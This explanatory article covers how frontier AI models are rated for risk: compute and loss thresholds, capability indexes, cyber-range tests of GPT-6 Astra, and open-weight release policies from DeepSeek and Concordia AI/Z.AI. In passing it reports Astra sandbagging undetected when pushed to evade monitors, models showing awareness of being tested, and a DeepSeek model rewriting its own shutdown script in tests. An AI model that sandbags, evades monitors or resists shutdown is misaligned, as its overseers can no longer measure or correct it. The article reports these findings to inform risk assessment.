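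Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights. For each token of training data, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and the training algorithm performs about four more per parameter to calculate how to adjust the weights.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta reported training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

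6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in some models is a fraction of the total. DeepSeek v3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the 37 billion gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using the full 671 billion would give a result 18 times too high. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. The provider has to add that compute separately.

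A developer can calculate a model's training compute in minutes, but outsiders often lack the figures. On his blog, Willison (2025) relays Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Without such statements, outsiders have to guess, and Anthropic says their guesses have usually been too high.

Compute appeals to lawmakers because it is a single number that a developer can work out in advance. California and New York both use 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability after *t* years is the original amount divided by 6ᵗ:

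| Years after the threshold is set | Operations needed for the same capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ |

The two-year figure is already lower than DeepSeek's total for v3. So a threshold that covers only the most capable models when a legislature adopts it will soon exclude equally capable models, unless someone keeps lowering it.

The sixfold figure is an average and may not hold for training runs of every size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson describes a technique that makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. If real improvements behave like this, small runs catch up more slowly than the table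 suggests. The table is therefore stronger evidence that a fixed threshold will fail than it is for any particular date of failure.

By late 2026, the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations no longer marked the frontier of capability, though it may still have covered a few models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from Anthropic reported in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). A reply to the post points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

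Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a lower compute threshold of 10²⁵, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. That threshold would cover more of Anthropic's own models, which makes the disclosure easier to believe, though it would also apply to smaller competitors. With sixfold progress a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about 15 months of progress. No compute threshold addresses narrow biological models, some of which are risky at a small fraction of this compute.

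Pretraining loss is another candidate for a simple number. It measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so lower is better. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures and proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Loss can thus give early warning of a jump. Kaplan's main objection is that it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds, and OpenAI's own older models bear this out. The capability scores here come from an index that Anthropic computes from many benchmarks:

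| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the stronger model. Developers could also make a model's loss look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing how they finish a training run, because customers don't pay for low loss. But to lower a model's score on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

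### Comparison with existing models

The simplest comparison is to run a new model and its competitors on the same benchmarks. The difficulty is that few models have taken all the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gets around this with item response theory, a method from exam design. A summary titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the method puts models and benchmarks on one scale. In a standard version, each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*:

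**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))**

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and more able models should score higher. A rater can therefore estimate a model's *C* from whichever benchmark scores are available.

Anthropic has its own version of the index. According to a companion summary, *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not comparable with Epoch's public ones. A provider therefore can't apply a cut-off from one version to the other.

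Even with a good index, a rating that compares a model with others depends on the date of the comparison. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. A model drops out of the Partnership's frontier tier sooner when the best score rises faster.

The rating also depends on whether unreleased models count as existing models. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on the company's index, while an unreleased internal model scored 186.3. A new model scoring between the two would have looked like a record to the public, although Anthropic's staff knew of a stronger one. Test settings matter too. As 机器之心 notes, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so the index doesn't rank the two companies fairly.

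Small differences in score mean little. Epoch's estimate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a tier began at 155, the model's true score could be on either side of the boundary.

The most serious safety problem is that a general score is a poor guide to any particular danger. Cheaper models can also be dangerous, though people tend to assume that the flagship is the dangerous one. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reported in August that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper, more efficient models. *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the model, released two months later, cost less than its predecessor and still reached OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk. Comparing models is more useful for judging marginal risk, meaning what a release would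 add to what people can already get.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

In a dangerous-capability test, the developer first writes down an ability that it would consider intolerable without strong safeguards, then looks for evidence that the model has it. In a biology example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices simulate key steps in an attack, some with access to the model and some without. The difference in their success rates measures the model's contribution.

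Hacking tests are easier to automate. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting flaws in software. In a cyber range, it has to break into a simulated network.

Developers set their thresholds differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In cyber, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways to reach Critical:

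- The model finds unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develops working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- The model devises and carries out a novel attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a single cyber threshold. A model crosses it if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had no formal cyber threshold and listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate further. Under these texts, the three companies could get the same result from the same test on the same model and draw different conclusions. Companies also revise their frameworks, as OpenAI was doing in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is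 rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so a provider that borrows a threshold should record which version it used.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, called OpenAI's High level for cyber capability vague and objected to its emphasis on automation, because a model could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates anything. It also considered the threshold for the Critical level extremely high. The criticism of High still holds, but Critical turned out to be attainable.

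### How OpenAI's models moved up

OpenAI's ratings changed quickly. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could rate High for cybersecurity risk, and it later gave GPT-5.6 Sol that rating.

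On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The provisional finding was useful because it let OpenAI tighten its precautions while testing continued.

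The evidence came from several kinds of test. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen older security flaws during training, so it built a benchmark from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. While working through them, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

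An outside firm found a large improvement too, though with a ceiling. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates on challenges that involve real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are a poor guide to which challenges a model can solve. A provider that set its threshold at "solves medium challenges" would be relying on the labeler's guess about difficulty.

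### The December 2026 cyber range result

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weak path for models to find. Each model started on an ordinary attack machine without login details for the company's network, and had to recover the stored form of an administrator's password in the research division. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run.

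| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The result fits the second route to Critical closely. Given only a goal, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools to reach it. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical three months earlier. If the model had still been rated High, this result would have been a strong reason to move it up, since either route is enough. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI thinks its findings support the Critical rating for both Astra models. The zero for GPT-5.6 Sol does not lower that model's rating, because High requires less than Zero Energy does.

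AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is the right choice for a capability rating, but it means the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with either model. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that made the network easier to attack than it should have been: no person or AI responded to the intrusion, one Windows security feature was off, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so these weaknesses alone don't explain the success, but a corrected range with active defenders might produce a lower score.

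The network was also small, without cloud services, real users or old software. These differences could bias the result in either direction. Old software, for instance, gives an attacker more ways in. A test on a simulated network can't settle whether a model reaches Critical by the first route, which is about many real systems. OpenAI's tests on browsers and operating systems are better evidence on that question.

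Most of the resources for such a test go into preparing it. A dozen runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price cost about $2,000, but AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with help from a security company. The company's chief executive had expected the range to remain difficult for models for much longer. Pass rates on Zero Energy no longer distinguish the two Astra models, but the time and cost of their runs still do.

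### One rating for each risk domain

Tests like these rate a model only on hacking. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High for biological risk, but in December the company was still preparing for the first models that might be High for cyber risk. A single overall rating for ChatGPT Agent would have misled people, because an average could have hidden the biological risk, and a rating based on the worst domain would have suggested that the model also needed the strictest protection against hacking.

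Separate ratings also lead to better precautions, since a filter for questions about biological viruses does not stop cyber attacks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assesses cyber offence as its own category. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, separates cyber attacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Each risk has its own red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which give early warning.

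Other schemes, such as the Partnership's three tiers and DeepSeek's L1 to L3 levels, classify whole models. A provider can combine the two approaches by using a model's highest domain rating to set its Partnership tier and the individual domain ratings to decide what each guideline requires in practice.

### Why results can mislead

A test shows what a model did under particular conditions, which often don't bring out its best performance. Getting that performance out of a model is called elicitation, which Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* defines as improving the scaffolding, tools and prompts around the model. If evaluators under-elicit a model, they rate it too low.

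Time limits can easily lead evaluators to underestimate a model's capability. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a 24-hour limit would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. Refusals can also lower scores, because a model that declines to attack a network scores zero whether or not it could have succeeded. OpenAI measured Astra's results on the V8 flaws using special access, not the default public configuration. AISI also expects that better scaffolding, larger budgets or a human guide could improve on the results from its range.

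Test awareness is harder to correct. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than in real use, or may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could sandbag without detection when researchers pushed it to evade the monitors. The experiment shows that the model can do this, but not that it does so unprompted.

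Awareness of being tested can distort tests of behaviour as well as tests of ability. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 showed the least misaligned behaviour, scoring 2.67 against 3.19 for the smaller Haiku 5.5. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, and Kaplan accepts that this makes the evidence preliminary.

Some errors make a model look more capable than it is, such as test questions that appeared in its training data or the router mistake in Zero Energy. But under-elicitation and sandbagging hide ability, and a provider that wants a lower rating has little reason to look for them. The provider should therefore treat a success as strong evidence of capability once it has checked the setup, and a failure as weak evidence against capability until evaluators have tried hard to get a better result. The standard OpenAI applied to Astra in August,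 "We cannot rule it out", is a good rule for borderline cases.

### When to rate a model again

A rating applies to one version of a model with a particular set of tools and form of access. The Partnership's update rule covers major new abilities, but smaller changes can matter just as much.

Further training can raise a model's capability after it has been rated. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. A provider that rated only the first version would have missed this increase. Fine-tuning a model for a specialised use calls for a new test in the affected domain, even if general scores barely change.

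OpenAI's description of Astra's cyber abilities includes the condition "with the right tools and access". A model's old hacking score no longer applies if the provider tested the model in a chat window and now wants to connect it to a command line, or if the provider lets it work for days instead of minutes.

Moving a model from an API to a public download doesn't change its abilities, but Tse and colleagues argue for more cautious capability triggers when the weights will be public, because the provider loses most of its controls. A test result that is acceptable behind an API could be too high for an open-weight release, so the provider has to compare it with a different threshold before releasing the weights.

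An unmodified model can become more dangerous when someone writes better scaffolding for it or finds a way around its safeguards. Tse and colleagues also count society's resilience as part of the risk, so better defences could justify a less cautious rating later. A provider can allow for both kinds of change by giving each rating an expiry date.

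## Deciding whether to publish model weights

Publishing the weights is the one release decision that a provider can't reverse. A provider that sells access through an API can still publish the weights later, but it can't return to API-only access after that. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" for this reason.

Waiting is worth more when deciding whether to publish weights than in other release decisions. A few months of hosted use can show the provider what customers do with the model, and the provider can still publish afterwards. If it publishes too early, the model stays available to people who will later have better scaffolding and cheaper hardware. For this reason, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) recommended a more thorough risk assessment before an open release, including a check of how easily someone could remove the safeguards and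 distribute the result. Waiting also holds back the researchers, small companies and security teams who would have used the published model in the meantime.

### Marginal risk in six steps

The usual way to weigh a release is to ask what it adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. Their analysis has six steps. Suppose a provider wants to publish a coding model that is good at finding flaws in software:

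1. Specify the threat. A criminal group with a modest budget uses the model to break into hospitals and demand a ransom.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. Such groups already attack hospitals with ordinary tools, and some use closed models.
3. List the existing defences, such as software updates, intrusion detection and backups.
4. Gather evidence of the marginal risk. Testers could compare how many systems a team breaks into with the new model and with the tools it already has.
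5. Judge how hard the added risk is to defend against. Hospitals might use the same model to find their own flaws, but they also need staff to fix them.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example that the group can afford the hardware.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies did not clearly assess the marginal risk for most of them. For example, a researcher might show that a model explains a dangerous procedure without checking whether a search engine explains it equally well. Researchers had also disagreed without addressing each other's arguments, because their studies covered different steps of assessing risk.

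The same paper considered the marginal risk low for automated vulnerability detection. But it was published in February 2024, long before any model could break into a hardened test network by itself, so a provider should repeat the analysis instead of relying on the paper's conclusion.

The method sets no exact assessment criteria, as *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) points out. A provider that completes all six steps has an estimate of the added risk but still needs a limit to compare it with.

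The choice of baseline can also determine the result. A new open-weight model may add little to what attackers can do with a leading closed model, but a great deal to what they can do with a web search. The closed model is a fair baseline only if it would actually help attackers, and they can't easily get that help if its filters block most requests for working attacks.

### How small increments add up

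The main weakness of marginal risk analysis is that it assesses each release separately. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that a long series of slight increases in risk can end in the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology, and compares this to a boiling frog. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the warning.

In a hypothetical example, a provider rejects any release that raises expected harm by more than 10%, and each new model raises it by 5% over the previous one. If the provider always compares a new model with its predecessor, it approves every release, and after ten of them expected harm is 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). If it compares each model with the situation before the first release, it rejects the second, because two 5% increases compound to 10.25%.

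The baseline for marginal risk changes because each published model, including those from other companies, adds to what people can already get. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that organisations have no common baseline and often benchmark against their competitors' models. Two providers can therefore publish equally dangerous models a month apart and report different marginal risks.

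The 2025 report's remedy is to set a stable level of tolerable risk, then measure increments against it. The report adds that better defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve, so total risk doesn't have to rise with every release. But a provider can claim this offset only if it has evidence that the defences exist.

### What open weights are good for

The benefits of publishing weights need the same scrutiny as the risks. The clearest benefit is to research. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights, as does the work of a team at AISI. Providers also regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them, whereas a downloaded model stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues add that researchers also need the training data to study where a model's biases come from.

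Open weights help with privacy because a hospital or bank can run the model on its own machines without sending records to the provider. They also let more people decide what counts as acceptable behaviour for the model, since users can change how it responds.

Competition from open models lowers prices. In AISI's tests, one long hacking exercise cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. However, developers of open models usually lack the usage logs that help closed developers improve their products, so they may compete less well over time.

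A 2026 incident made the case for local defence more concrete. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, was investigating a breach that involved OpenAI's models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 because the guardrails on US frontier models blocked its requests. Filters that can't distinguish investigators from intruders delay both, and investigators may have less time.

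A fair comparison would measure marginal benefit as well as marginal risk. If a similar open-weight model is already available, another adds less privacy, competition and research access than the first did. Providers tend to account for existing models when they estimate risks but forget to when they estimate benefits.

### Whom withholding delays

Keeping weights private only delays people who have no other way to get a similar model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this into a simple model. Each group acquires an adequate substitute at a random time, at an average rate of λ per year. If the provider publishes now, the expected capability that the release adds for a group *t* years later is:

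**added capability = q × e^(−λt)**

Here *q* is how useful the model is to the group, and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who can steal weights or build their own model, and 0.70 for the many scattered defenders. Opportunistic attackers have a rate close to zero. With *q* set to 1 for everyone, the results are:

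| Group | Added after one year | Added after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Defenders | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 1 | About 1 |

On these assumptions, withholding the weights hinders defenders more than it hinders a state agency, but it keeps the foundation model from amateurs almost completely. The rates are illustrative, not estimates from data. In a fuller version of the analysis, controlled access, early access for defenders, open weights with safeguards and open weights with minimal restrictions are each best for some set of inputs. The analysis therefore can't settle whether to publish, but it helps identify what a review should measure, above all how quickly each group would find a substitute.

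### DeepSeek's rule

Two recent Chinese documents turn these considerations into decision rules. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. It covers cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, DeepSeek's evaluators establish for each domain what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

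DeepSeek then compares the model with two reference sets, one of open-weight models and one of leading closed models. The comparison gives the model a tier in each domain:

| Tier | Position in the domain | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard risk assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation (preferably with measures that still work after release), tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
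| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | No release unless a red-line analysis finds a documented safety margin; committee approval |

A red-line analysis compares the risk that remains after safeguards with an outcome that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. The distance between them is the safety margin. For each hazard, DeepSeek's staff record severity, likelihood, uncertainty, and marginal and cumulative contribution. They record cumulative contribution because small increases in risk can go unnoticed as they add up.

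DeepSeek approves hosted service and weight release separately. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in a recent Concordia AI evaluation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. The model people download comes without those guardrails, so approval based on the 12% figure would not cover it.

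If the residual risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). The ethics committee has at least seven members. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* lists management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations staff, with outside experts invited when necessary. DeepSeek separates the teams that evaluate models from those that release them, but product staff on the committee help approve the release, and outsiders need not take part.

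The policy sets no numerical limits and does not commit DeepSeek to publishing its full margin analyses. DeepSeek promises a model card with the main results and the reasons for each release, so readers will know that the company found a margin but may be unable to check how wide it was. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will strictly follow their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The policy is only days old, so it offers no evidence on this yet.

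### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Concordia AI and Z.AI published their framework for open-weight models in November 2026. Instead of starting with competitors, it combines four considerations:

- Deployment environment: where people will run the model, and what oversight exists there. After a weight release the provider must assume every setting, from a hospital to an unregulated private project.
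- Threat source: who or what could cause harm. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers with a single powerful computer, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own.
- Enabling capability: what the model makes possible after a well-resourced adversary has modified it.
- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for instance through good cybersecurity or mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

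The different kinds of threat source matter most in combination. If a professional team removes a safeguard and uploads the modified weights, an amateur can use them without knowing how to remove the safeguard.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three considerations together exceed what society can absorb. The framework supplies no formula for this and recommends an overall judgement. The evaluators then place the model in a zone:

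| Zone | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have modified | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with mitigation by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict or stage the release, for example with an API or vetted researchers first |
| Red | The model crosses a red line for its domain | Suspend the release and re-evaluate |

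Tse and colleagues also compare a model with closed models, but mainly to decide how much scrutiny it needs. A model more capable than the best closed models needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while a simplified evaluation is enough for one well below them.

### One model under both rules

A hypothetical coding model is better at hacking than any open-weight model but worse than the leading closed ones. In the other three domains, it is weaker than the best open-weight model. Hostile fine-tuning makes it more useful to attackers but does not take it across a red line.

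Under DeepSeek's rule, the model is L2 for cyber attacks and L1 for everything else, so publishing its weights requires meeting all the L2 conditions. Under the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework, evaluators would consider that anyone can run the model, that a skilled team can modify it for others, and that many organisations are slow to fix their software. They would probably choose yellow. Either approach would probably lead to extra testing followed by a staged release.

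Small changes to the example separate the rules:

| Change | DeepSeek | Concordia AI and Z.AI |
|---|---|---|
| A competitor publishes weights that are better at hacking | Falls to L1 | Probably still yellow, though the marginal risk is lower |
| All existing models are poor at biology, and this one is slightly less poor | L3 for biology, with a wide margin that is easy to document | Green for biology |
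| Defenders fix most of the flaws that the model can exploit | Still L2 | May become green |
| The model crosses a red line, but a published model crosses it by more | L1, which requires no red-line analysis | Red |

The last row is the most worrying. DeepSeek won't proceed with any release whose residual risk it finds unacceptable, but reviewers are least likely to look closely at L1.

DeepSeek's rule is easier to apply consistently because reviewers with the same scores should usually agree on the tier, but could easily disagree about how resilient a society is. The framework's advantage is that it addresses danger directly, and its result doesn't change just because another company made progress.

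DeepSeek rates the risk of loss of control for every release. Tse and colleagues include red lines for it but leave it out of their account of what openness changes, because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. The 40% and 12% results suggest that guardrails can matter for this risk too, at least in tests.

### Whether open weights need lower thresholds

A rough calculation shows why Tse and colleagues want lower capability thresholds for open-weight models. It assumes that harm equals the model's usefulness to attackers multiplied by the share of attempts that get through. If a hosted provider's filters and account bans stop 80% of attempts, its model can be five times as useful to attackers as an open-weight model before it causes the same harm. If they stop only 20%, it can be only 1.25 times as useful.

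The argument therefore depends on how well the hosted controls work, and they sometimes fail. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not block exploit development in government tests. A hosted model with such safeguards should not have a higher threshold for cyber attacks than a downloadable one.

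Lowering the threshold by the full amount can also count the same risk twice. If testers have already fine-tuned the model to make it as harmful as possible, its score includes most of what an attacker could gain by modifying it. The lack of monitoring, the wider range of users and the inability to recall the weights still justify lowering the threshold, but by less than for a score from the unmodified model.

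Defensive uses are a reason to set the threshold higher. Tse and colleagues accept that community safety work may justify raising it over time. They don't specify how much lower it should be at the start, and no single number would suit every domain. A provider can defend its own figure by recording which misuse attempts its hosted controls stop in practice, and whether the capability score was measured before or after hostile fine-tuning.

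### How far open-weight models trail

The lag between closed and open models determines how long defenders have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

The estimate combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

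A gap in months is a weak measure of how far behind open models remain in capability. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested Kimi K3 and found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading US models at attacking software. If the interval holds, an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra, released in early September 2026, between January and April 2027. It is sensible for defenders to be ready by then, but the estimate is a poor forecast of when a match will occur.

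The gap between open-weight and closed models can differ in other domains. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risks. The best models were all within five points of estimated expert performance, so the test may have become too easy to separate them. Still, this test would not have supported a provider's assumption that the gap in biology was several months.

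### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks, citing the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. During that time, selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

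The model used the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, acknowledges that cyber capability developed faster than the company expected. The card gives these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench: developing attacks | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
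| ExploitGym: tasks solved within six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

DeepSeek's rule did not exist yet, but under it these scores would have put GLM-5.3 at L3 on CyberGym and L2 on the other two tests, so its tier would have depended on the choice of test. The tests that require a working exploit are more relevant to a decision about attacks, but a cautious reviewer would still have to explain why the higher tier didn't apply.

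Whether two weeks was enough depends on how fast the partners could turn early access into protection. In Commey's model, a head start only helps if defenders deploy a fix before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. With the same kind of random timing, the probability is:

**P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy fixes, λ is the attackers' substitution rate and τ is the delay in years. If defenders take a month on average (μ = 12) and λ is 0.95, a two-week delay succeeds 36% of the time and a three-month delay 89% of the time. The one-month average is an assumption and may be too short. Z.AI reported that its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, whose maintainers have to write and distribute the fixes.

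The delay was a real but temporary precaution. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for the models most capable of exploiting flaws. The model's download page has since recorded about 410,000 downloads in a month and lists three fine-tuned and 37 compressed versions. Tse and colleagues reasonably present the release as an example of good staging, although Z.AI co-wrote their framework.

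### When a competitor releases first

Both boundaries in DeepSeek's rule depend on what other companies do. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 on ExploitBench in Z.AI's comparison. If that test alone decided the tier, a new model scoring 40 would have been L2 while Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model, and would have become L1 as soon as Z.AI published GLM-5.3. Its developer could then have skipped the red-line analysis, even though the model itself had not changed.

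Once attackers can download a stronger model, withholding a weaker one prevents little harm, provided the stronger model is an adequate substitute for the task in question. It might not be if it needs hardware that few people can afford, or if its developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data. As Commey notes, one model can substitute for another in finding vulnerabilities but not in autonomous intrusion.

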